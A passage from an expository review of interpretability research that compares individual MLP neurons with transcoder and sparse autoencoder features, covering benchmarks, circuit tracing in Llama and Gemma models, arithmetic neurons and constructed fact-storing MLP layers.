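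To check whether transcoder features were readable, the researchers mixed 50 of them with 50 sparse autoencoder features from the same layer of Pythia-410M and judged the top examples of each without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The test didn't include any neurons.

Templeton and colleagues compared learned features with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They trained autoencoders on its residual stream to find the features. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Another model's explanations were also much better for random features than for random neurons. The features also had clear effects on the model's output. For example, raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation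 made the model describe itself as the bridge.

This was a reasonable case for learned features, but two choices in the comparison put neurons at a disadvantage. Each feature counted once, no matter how rarely it fired. The features were also usually at zero, while the raw neurons they were compared with were active at some low level on much of the text.

### Neurons on a benchmark for autoencoders

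*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, by Ye and colleagues, tests neurons with SAEBench, a benchmark for learned features. The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. For the fourth row, the researchers kept only the ten strongest neurons on each token and set the others to zero. The last column comes from a separate test in which one of the researchers looked for patterns in the top examples of 50 units per method.

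| Units | Sparse probing | Automatic explanation | Readable, out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.782 | 15 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.790 | 27 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 | 14 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.768 | 0.772 | 18 |
| Randomly initialised transformer | 0.798 | 0.679 | not tested |

Sparse probing trains a classifier to predict a property of the text, such as its sentiment, from the activations of a few units. Neurons scored 0.019 below the autoencoder, far less than the uncertainty of about 0.16 in each score.

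This close result is less impressive given the last row, where a model with random weights scored 0.798 despite having learned nothing about sentiment. Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so the classifier can learn from labelled examples which activations go with "wonderful" and "terrible". Most of every score in that column therefore reflects the words in the text and the classifier, not what the model has learned.

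Only the part of the score above 0.798 could be due to training. The autoencoder scored 0.048 above that level and the neurons 0.029, so the autoencoder's lead looks much larger than in the raw scores, but it's still within the noise. The benchmark may not be sensitive enough to separate good units from mediocre ones.

The automatic explanation scores are more useful. In this test, a language model describes what activates a unit and then uses the description to predict the unit's activations on new text. Neurons scored clearly lower than the autoencoder, but keeping only the ten strongest closed most of the gap. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B, where all neurons scored 0.751, the ten strongest 0.807 and the autoencoder 0.817. This suggests much of the neurons' disadvantage comes from their weak activations.

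Neurons did better on one measure because they hardly ever split a simple concept, such as words starting with S, among several units, which learned features often did. The autoencoder was better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession (0.170 against 0.041), but Ye and colleagues warn that these scores are very unstable.

They describe the methods as comparable in the human test as well. That seems fair for the autoencoder but not for the transcoder, which had almost twice as many readable units as the neurons, though many of the extra ones responded to something superficial, such as a particular word. The annotator could see no pattern in most of the neurons and autoencoder features.

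Ye and colleagues also compared the transcoder's values with the neurons' values. Only 3.2% of the transcoder's features had a cosine above 0.9 with any neuron, and for 66% the cosine with the closest neuron was below 0.3. They couldn't tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or invented features that the model doesn't use.

### Neurons inside the transcoder

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied the same overlap, but counted how often features fire as well as how many there are. They treated each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. Each unit's key is its effective input direction, which is the up vector plus or minus the gate vector. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its key and value each have a cosine above 0.6 (0.7 in some tests) with the key and value of the same neuron. Unrelated vectors in Gemma 3 4B typically have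 a cosine of around 0.02, so these matches can't be accidental.

When a feature's value closely matched a neuron's and their keys also matched, the neuron's activation was usually an excellent predictor of when the feature would fire. The feature typically fired about a third as often as the neuron, so it covers only some of the neuron's contexts.

The results below are for transcoders with 262,144 features each, in a layer two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model.

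| Model | Neurons in the layer, counting each sign | Neuron features | Share of all features | Share of activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13,824 | 15,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20,480 | 23,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30,720 | 41,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43,008 | 97,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

In the smallest model, features that match a neuron are only 6% of the dictionary, but they fire about 22 times as often as the others and so account for 58% of activations. This probably explains much of the disagreement with earlier work. A learned feature picked at random from the dictionary most likely doesn't match a neuron, but one picked from those active on a given word probably does.

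The 27B figure may overstate the share of activations. The transcoder has more than twice as many neuron features as the layer has signed neurons, so many of these features must match the same neuron as another feature. If several features that match one neuron fire together, they inflate the share.

Neuron features also usually made up a larger share of active features in later layers. In the same four transcoders, with the stricter threshold of 0.7, their share averaged 12% to 27% over the first half of the model and 43% to 55% over the second half. Most transcoders for Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern, but in Qwen 3 1.7B the share fell from 26% to 14%.

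### What the other features correspond to

If a feature reflects something in the MLP layer, it should reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both. With 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, the number that recurred rose only to 22,000, barely more than the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. About half of those 22,000 were neuron features.

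Those transcoders used TopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. The result was very different for a transcoder that used JumpReLU, another common rule, which gives each feature its own threshold. Of its 262,144 features, 67,000 recurred, and only about 13,000 of those were neuron features. Around four in five of the recurring features were therefore not neurons, and the researchers don't know what they are. This exception is serious because all the Gemma transcoders in the table use JumpReLU.

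The training method also affects the features that don't recur. In the TopK transcoders, the keys of neuron features had moved completely away from their random starting directions, but the other keys still had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs, and many had hardly moved. When every key instead started near a neuron's input direction, 92% of features had a final cosine above 0.5 with a neuron on the input side, compared with 11% after a random start. A key's direction may therefore depend as much on where it started as on what the layer computes.

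Another test is whether the transcoder's output depends on the same parts of the input as the MLP layer's. Suppose the layer writes "basketball" whenever it reads "Jordan", and every "Jordan" in the training text follows "Michael". A transcoder feature that reads "Michael" would reproduce the layer's output on every "Michael Jordan" in that text. But slightly increasing "Jordan" in the input, without changing "Michael", would change the layer's output and not the transcoder's.

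The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output changes for a small change in each input. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder. It was just as high for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features together.

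Part of this difference is expected, because the layer's Jacobian is exactly a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies an active neuron must match some of it. But a feature that combined a few active neurons should match some of it too, and the other features mostly didn't. Even the full transcoder's 0.3 is low, which is a good reason not to treat its features as a description of how the layer computes its output. But the test covers only small changes, and the features might do better at predicting the effect of large ones.

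A transcoder's failure to find a combination of neurons also doesn't show that the MLP lacks it. The researchers trained a second MLP layer, with the same design and width as the original, to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in the copy, though a perfect copy was possible. Since training missed more than a quarter of the neurons under these ideal conditions, a transcoder could easily miss real combinations of neurons.

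### Word pairs, early layers and weak activations

Transcoders are clearly better at reproducing an MLP layer's output than a small set of its neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest few dozen neurons in each layer approximates the layer's output worse than a constant vector does. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, but the reconstruction of the layer's output was still much worse.

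They infer that some of what transcoders capture has little effect on the model's behaviour. That may be right, but the comparison favours the neurons because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to match the layer's output.

Transcoders have their biggest advantage over neurons on word pairs such as "social security", which Gurnee and colleagues had used as evidence of superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 pairs. For each one, they searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best distinguished the pair from text with only one of its words. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron never did.

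The size of this gap depends heavily on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 0.6% for neurons, 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, and 21.7% for a transcoder trained so that smaller parts of its dictionary also work on their own. The two transcoders distinguished the pairs equally well, so a feature can detect a pair well and still respond more strongly to something else.

The neurons also carry the information, but no single neuron carries all of it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best single neurons in Gemma averaged between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer, and the best transcoder features between 0.96 and 0.99. With eight units per pair, the neurons reached 0.98 to 0.99, almost as high as the transcoder. This is consistent with each pair activating several neurons that also respond to many other phrases.

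Superposition also implies that a model with more neurons should share them less. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 90,000 neurons per layer in the experts that its router chooses between. For 20.1% of the pairs, the best of these neurons had the pair in its strongest example. That is far higher than for any dense model in the study, though one model isn't much evidence.

Weak activations are the other main problem for neurons. In one test, a language model received ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then predicted which of the two units a new text activated. It was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when all the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when they came from the whole range.

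A transcoder can isolate a concept that individual neurons mix with others, as an example from Gemma 3 4B shows. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and a third to similar-sounding words like "red", "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder had features whose top examples contained only "red", and their values were close to mixtures of the values of these and a few other neurons. The best match between a feature and a single neuron had a cosine of 0.73, and a mixture of four neurons raised it to 0.85.

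Google's transcoder for the same layer had only neuron features at this point, including one that mixed "red" with "transparent" as its neuron did. So a neuron feature can be faithful to the model and still have more than one meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure how much the model uses the cleaner "red" features.

### Building features from groups of neurons

If the model's real features are small groups of neurons, one could look for the groups directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, record a layer's activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as

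A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z lists one group's weights on the neurons, and the method sets all but the largest to zero. The matrix Y records how strongly each group is active on each token. Its entries can't be negative, so groups can be added but not subtracted. If neuron j has weight zᵢⱼ in group i, the group's value is Σⱼ zᵢⱼ vⱼ, a weighted sum of the values already in the down-projection.

The researchers tested the groups by amplifying each one while the model continued the words "I think that". Another language model then judged whether the text had become more about the group's concept. The groups in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B did better than sparse autoencoder features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat a method that starts from labelled examples of the concept. They were about as good as publicly available autoencoders at detecting their concepts in new text.

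Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups per layer, and only 100 in the amplification test, while the public autoencoders have tens of thousands of features. A hundred groups probably cover broad, common themes, which may be easier to amplify than narrow ones, so the results don't show that groups could describe a whole layer.

Their most interesting result concerns the days of the week. The groups for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers amplified the core and each day's own neurons separately, and measured how the scores of the seven words changed. These are the results for the core and for Tuesday's neurons, for three of the days:

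| Neurons amplified | "Monday" | "Tuesday" | "Wednesday" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared core | +5.8 | +5.7 | +5.4 |
| Tuesday's own | −3.3 | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| Total, if the effects add | +2.5 | +6.2 | +3.2 |

The core neurons promote all the days about equally. Tuesday's own neurons barely promote "Tuesday", which ranks first mainly because they suppress the other days. Read alone, their answer is closer to "not Monday or Wednesday" than to "Tuesday", much like the hypothetical neuron that wrote "swimming minus basketball" for Michael Phelps. Thursday's neurons fit the neuron-level reading better, because they raise "Thursday" by 4.5 and lower most of the other days only slightly.

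### How much of the neuron-level reading this restores

The transcoder results weaken the case that neurons are arbitrary units. In the later layers of several models, transcoders could learn any keys and values but often learned those of the neurons, and these were the features that best matched how the layer responds to small changes. Neurons are also about as easy to interpret as learned features if we keep only strong activations and treat positive and negative ones separately. For those activations, reading each neuron as a single question is a much better approximation than it seemed in 2023.

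A matching feature shows that a neuron is a real unit of the computation, but the neuron may still have more than one meaning. A transcoder might well recover the neurons of an MLP layer with random weights too, since copying them would reduce its error. There is also little evidence on whether a neuron's value is the right answer to its question, because the readability tests mostly covered what activates a unit. Groups of neurons still look like the better unit in early layers, where the athlete study located the lookup of facts and where neurons do worst on word pairs.

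## Tracing answers through individual neurons

Researchers usually test learned features by starting with a neuron or feature and checking what activates it. Arora and colleagues started with an answer, such as "have" after "The secretaries near the cars", and looked for the neurons that produce it. They found that surprisingly few neurons were enough to produce the answer.

Even in a small circuit, a neuron that is essential for choosing a verb can also take part in many unrelated tasks. Finding a small circuit therefore supports the neuron-level reading only if each neuron in it also has a single, clear role.

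### Scoring a circuit

Arora and colleagues score a circuit with two ablation tests. One keeps the circuit and sets every other neuron to its average activation, and the other sets only the circuit's neurons to their averages. Let m be the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

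where m(nothing) is the result with every neuron at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The second name is confusing, because a lower number means a more complete circuit.)

Suppose m is 4.2 for the whole model and 0.2 when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.6, its completeness is (0.6 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 0.1.

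The completeness test detects circuits that have backups. If other neurons take over when a circuit is removed, the circuit can have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness will also be close to 1.

A circuit can pass both tests even if its neurons each have more than one meaning. In the four-neuron layer that stored six facts, neurons 1 and 2 together represent Michael Jordan's sport. If texts mention the six subjects equally often, every neuron's average activation is 0.5. On a text about Jordan, the score for his sport is 1. Setting neurons 3 and 4 to their averages leaves the score at 1, while setting neurons 1 and 2 to their averages lowers it to 0.5, the same as averaging all four. Neurons 1 and 2 are therefore a perfect circuit for Jordan's sport, although each also helps store two unrelated facts.

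### Two hundred neurons for choosing a verb

The agreement test comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which reported that fewer than 100 learned features explained most of a model's performance on it. The test has four kinds of sentence, some with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. For each kind, Arora and colleagues chose the circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of sentences and scored it on 40 other pairs.

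The researchers argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at an unfair disadvantage by using the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of the activations of its neurons. One neuron's value can have nonzero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates, so a single important neuron can look like thousands of slightly important coordinates. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, with a similar reduction in Gemma 2 2B.

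The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of sparse autoencoder features. A better way of choosing the neurons closed the gap, and about 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons in total. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two, so there may be fewer than 200 different neurons.

These neurons account for the model's choice between two verb forms, but not for everything it needs to write a verb. If a neuron is equally active after singular and plural subjects, its activation barely changes when the researchers set it to its average. They can then leave it out of the circuit even if the model can't produce a sensible verb without it.

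*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that smaller circuits tend to be less faithful, so a circuit's size means little without its faithfulness score. This matters when comparing the 200 neurons with a later result from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026). *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry the main signal for agreement in Pythia 1B. But when tracking how the circuit shrank, the researchers looked for the fewest neurons that passed 50% on two related measures, a much looser standard than near-perfect scores.

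Pythia 1B got 99.0% of the sentence pairs right after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and 94.8% at the end. Early on, its circuit for subject-verb agreement was a diffuse collection of neurons. The circuit later became much smaller, and a different attention head began carrying the subject's number to the verb. A model can therefore be good at agreement with either a diffuse circuit or a compact one, and you can't tell which from its answers.

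Some neurons in the Llama circuit are easy to name, such as one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others are harder to name. A neuron in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positively on what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. Both patterns involve the plural, but "is the subject plural?" would describe the second pattern poorly.

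### How the method chooses neurons

The most direct way to find the important neurons would be to ablate all 459,000 one at a time, at every position and on every sentence. Attribution methods estimate the effects from gradients instead. If a neuron has activation a, and increasing a slightly raises m at a rate of ∂m/∂a, its estimated contribution is

a × ∂m/∂a

This estimate would be exact if the rest of the model were linear. Because it isn't, the slope at the neuron's current activation can poorly predict what happens when the activation falls to zero. Integrated gradients, the older method used to search for knowledge neurons, averages the slope over several steps. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which required ten backward passes.

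The newer method, *RelP* (2025), needs only one. It first runs the model normally, then freezes some of the quantities that make it nonlinear: the attention weight on each position, the scale used in each rescaling step, and how far each neuron's gate is open. It then calculates the slopes in this simplified model.

Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two readings. If the readings are 3 and 2, the product is 6. The slope with respect to the first reading is 2, so its credit is 3 × 2 = 6. The second reading's credit is 2 × 3 = 6. The credits add up to 12, twice the product, so the method halves them. Without this correction, a path's score would double every time it passed through a gated layer.

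Because the method freezes attention, it can't measure a neuron's effect on the attention patterns of later heads. This doesn't seem to matter much for agreement, because the researchers scored the chosen neurons in the original model, with nothing frozen.

Tracing the connections between neurons made the circuit look much less simple. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. That is too many to read in a diagram, even though a list of 200 neurons may be short enough to read.

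### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question seems to need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already studied this kind of question using learned features, and Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they could find the same steps using ordinary neurons.

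The tracing identified 257 neurons with high attribution scores. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

| Group | Neurons | Examples from their descriptions | Did steering change the top answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
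| State | 6 | "state" in several languages; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Yes, to capitals of other states |
| Say a capital | 4 | all mention "capital" | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | one responds to words ending in "un" | Yes |

The six groups match those in the earlier study, even though that study used a different model and a different kind of unit. Suppressing the Texas group gave the most convincing result. The model still named a state capital, but of the wrong state, as expected if those neurons supplied "Texas" to a later step.

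The State group had equally sensible descriptions and high attribution scores, but steering it did not change the top answer. Perhaps "capital" and "Dallas" are enough to suggest Austin, or other neurons carry the same information. Either way, a neuron can have a relevant label and a high score without determining the answer.

Another test scaled the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, from zero to twice its normal level on 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This intervention is much gentler than multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3, so the result is good evidence that the model relies on this neuron in ordinary use.

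However, the neuron has the same effect for many states, so it can't be where the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Its role is closer to "name the capital, not the state". That is a clear role for a single neuron, but it concerns the kind of answer the question calls for. All 50 questions asked for a capital, so the test doesn't show what the neuron does in other contexts.

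### What the labels leave uncertain

The 23 neurons are only 9% of those the tracing found. The researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense, so they were likely to form a sensible diagram. The other 234 may include neurons that do the same jobs but have misleading descriptions, or neurons whose contribution nobody can yet describe. The steering results are better evidence than the diagram, but they don't cover those 234 neurons.

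Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many positions. These neurons are always active, so they probably don't explain why the answer is Austin and not Sacramento. But the model may still depend on their output, and an account of how it answers the question would have to include them.

The neuron descriptions are another weak point. A language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron, and an automatic test kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. Arora and colleagues checked how useful these descriptions were on 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. For every possible last digit of the sum, at least one neuron's attribution score separated sums ending in that digit from the rest very well, but the descriptions rarely mentioned this role. In the table, a separation of 0.5 is chance and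 1 is perfect.

| Neuron | Contributes when | Separation | Automatic description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 21, 10677 | the sum ends in 1 | 0.999 | the word "and" before lists |
| Layer 28, 10436 | the sum ends in 7 | 0.990 | years such as 2017 and 1797, in texts about US presidents |
| Layer 24, 8034 | the tens digit of the sum is 6 | 0.882 | history, notably Lyndon B. Johnson |

The last two descriptions may be too narrow rather than wrong. Johnson was president for most of the 1960s, so the Johnson neuron may respond to "sixty-something" in both dates and sums. The neuron for years ending in 7 could respond more generally to numbers ending in 7. But "and" has no obvious connection to sums ending in 1, so that neuron may have two roles. Someone who relied on the descriptions to find the model's arithmetic neurons would miss all three.

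### Number patterns instead of stored sums

Arithmetic is a good test of the question-and-answer picture because a model could in principle store each answer in its own neuron, such as one that activates on "226 − 68" and outputs "158". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a different mechanism in four models, with the most detailed results for Llama 3 8B.

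Few neurons in each layer had a large effect on the answers. The model could still do the arithmetic when the researchers kept only the 200 most important neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of the layer, and set the others to their average activations. They then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and compared the plots with simple rules, such as "the result is between 150 and 180" or "both numbers are odd". For each of the four operations, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons matched at least one rule. A match required an overlap of only 60%, so many of these labels are approximate.

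The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". In a simplified example, three such neurons could answer 226 − 68 if one added a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 130 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Only 158 would get all three points. None of these neurons represents 158 in particular, and each one helps with thousands of other problems.

These neurons fit part of the neuron-level reading well, because many have a question that is easy to state and some write a matching set of answers. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often write something for later layers to use, rather than an answer. But the answer to a problem comes from the sum of many neurons, and removing one neuron wouldn't erase a particular result.

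If the rules are about numbers, the neurons should follow the same rules however the problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested this in July 2026 with problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Keeping only these shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, while ablating them quickly destroyed it. Ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

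The paper also examines problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The paper concludes that the failures come from how active the neurons are, not from the use of different neurons. That seems right but incomplete, because the copied activations came from a run that had already solved the same problem. The original fault could lie earlier, for example in how attention picks the numbers out of a word problem.

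The shared neurons' importance was more stable across formats than their roles, so the circuit carried over better than the labels of its neurons did. Each neuron could match several types of rule, and only 30.6% matched exactly the same types in all three formats (53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication). Partial overlap was much more common, so the neurons don't change roles completely.

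### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a much smaller group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They located the directions in the residual stream that carry the result of an addition, then searched layer 18 for neurons whose values point strongly in those directions. They found 28, or 0.2% of the layer.

The same neurons help with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers set either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero. For the last three tasks, the table covers additions of up to one full cycle, such as 12 months.

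| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Days of the week | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

The neurons' activations rise and fall regularly as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A period of 10 means that a neuron reacts similarly to 12, 22 and 32. For a period T, the model represents a sum n as an angle on a circle:

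angle = 360° × n / T

With a period of 100, the sums 22 and 23 are only 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse. With a period of 2, they are on opposite sides of the circle, but 22 and 24 are at the same point. Together, the periods identify the number. Setting just the two neurons with a period of 2 to zero made the model give more probability to neighbouring numbers, such as 21 and 23 when the correct sum was 22.

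Neurons with the same period produce an angle together. Each neuron's value is a fixed arrow on the circle, and its activation stretches, shrinks or reverses the arrow. The six neurons with a period of 5 have arrows that point in various directions, but these add up to an arrow that points roughly at the right angle.

A neuron's key and value do match in one respect, because neurons that respond with a given period also write to the circle with that period. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) had already found that this was often true. But each neuron's value is only part of an answer.

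This account is closer to a general method for adding than to a set of unrelated rules, though the two overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 7 has a period of 10, so both studies could be describing many of the same neurons. The difference between 28 neurons and 3,200 doesn't show that one study found a more efficient circuit, because Nikankin and colleagues ablated the less important neurons in all the middle and late layers, while Feucht and colleagues changed only layer 18 and left the rest of the model intact. Feucht and colleagues also think they missed some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 mostly hurt accuracy on sums of two large numbers.

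Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in transcoders for layer 18. In one with 131,072 features, they selected the 87 that write most strongly in the directions that carry the sum. Subtracting these features' contributions from the layer's output cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as low as the 23.6% they report for zeroing the 28 neurons. Most of the 87 features closely match one of those neurons, so the transcoder largely recovered the same neurons.

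The match between features and neurons is only part of the explanation. Removing only the 63 features that closely match a neuron lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, but removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. The 24 features probably carry some of the same information as the other 63, which would explain why removing them alone had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski think the 24 are artifacts of incomplete training, but if those features contributed nothing, removing all 87 should have left accuracy near 75%.

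## MLPs constructed to store facts

A model has to store a fact such as Ireland's capital somewhere, whereas it can work out a sum that it never stored. Some researchers calculate weights that make an MLP layer store a given list of facts, instead of searching a trained model for its facts. Because they construct the weights themselves, they know exactly what every neuron does.

They call the list a fact set. It consists of F input vectors, F answer vectors and a mapping that assigns one answer to each input. An input vector might stand for "capital of Ireland" and its answer vector for "Dublin". The layer stores the fact set if, for every input, its output has a larger dot product with the right answer vector than with any other. Language models choose their most likely next token in the same way, so the output only has to favour "Dublin", not equal it. (The papers call these vectors keys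 and values, but here those words still mean a neuron's weights.)

### One neuron per fact

The simplest design gives each fact its own neuron, with the input vector as its key and the answer vector as its value. Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and random directions. Among a million such vectors in 1,000 dimensions, almost certainly no two have a dot product above 0.3. With a bias of −0.5, each input activates only its own neuron, and the layer outputs half of that fact's answer vector.

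If each neuron stores one fact, each fact takes 2d parameters, where d is the width of the residual stream. A million facts at d = 1,000 take 2 billion parameters. GPT-3's 4.7 million MLP neurons could hold at most 4.7 million facts this way.

A counting argument like Adler and Shavit's gives the minimum for any design. With F possible answers for each of F inputs, there are F^F fact sets, but W parameters of b bits each have only 2^(bW) settings. A layer can therefore store every fact set only if

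bW ≥ F log₂ F

For a million facts, the right-hand side is about 20 million bits, or 20 bits per fact. At 2 bits per parameter, 10 million parameters could be enough, which is 200 times fewer than the one-neuron design needs.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer much like the one-neuron design, chosen because it's easy to analyse. The layer has three neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer. For Jack and Boston, one neuron reads "Jack" plus any relation that links the two, such as "was born in", and writes "Boston". The other two recover the relation or the subject from the remaining parts. Each neuron squares its reading, so a full match gives 2² = 4 and a half match gives 1. The right answer gets a total of 4 and every wrong answer gets 2.

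These neurons fit the neuron-level reading almost perfectly, but 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers require 3 million neurons. The design uses perpendicular vectors, so every word needs its own dimension. The researchers note that a layer can store the same facts with far fewer parameters if the vectors may overlap.

### How much trained models store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models on made-up biographies with a known information content. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Raising the precision of the weights from 16 to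 32 bits increased the average stored per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

Each biography contains roughly 50 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, could store the biographies of about 4.5 million of the made-up people. The model has 36,864 neurons, or about one for every 120 people, so it couldn't have a neuron for each person, let alone for each fact.

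Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with no MLP layers also came close to storing 2 bits per parameter, so this capacity doesn't show that the MLP layers hold the facts. Models also store fewer facts per parameter when trained on ordinary text than on biographies alone. When the training data contained seven junk tokens for every useful one, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. A GPT-3 neuron has 24,576 weights, enough for about 2,500 facts of 20 bits each at 2 bits per weight, or about 120 if the capacity is 20 times lower.

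Capacity also depends on the numerical precision used in training. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained 10-million-parameter models in which most weights could take only three values. These models had 24% of the capacity of ordinary ones, though their perplexity was only 1.4 times higher.

### Short codes for the answers

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) showed that a d × d matrix can store only d facts if the input vectors are perpendicular, but close to d², ignoring factors of log F, if they point in random directions and so overlap. They also constructed an MLP layer with random keys, in which each neuron's value is a weighted sum of the answers to all the facts. Their proof requires about (log F)¹¹ times the minimum number of parameters.

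A Stanford group removed that factor. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, build a layer of gated neurons in four steps:

1. Multiply an output vector for each answer by a random matrix, to give the answer a short code of a few numbers.
2. Choose every neuron's gate vector at random.
3. Solve for the up vectors. With the gates fixed, each code number is a linear function of the up vectors, so this means solving a system of linear equations with one equation per fact. Almost any set of inputs has a solution if each code number has at least F/d neurons.
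4. Use the random matrix again in the down-projection, to turn the code back into a full-length vector that favours the right answer.

The code makes the layer efficient. Without it, the layer would have to produce all d coordinates of the answer, using F/d neurons for each, or one neuron per fact in total. If a code of 200 numbers is long enough for a million facts at d = 1,000, the layer needs 200,000 neurons instead of a million.

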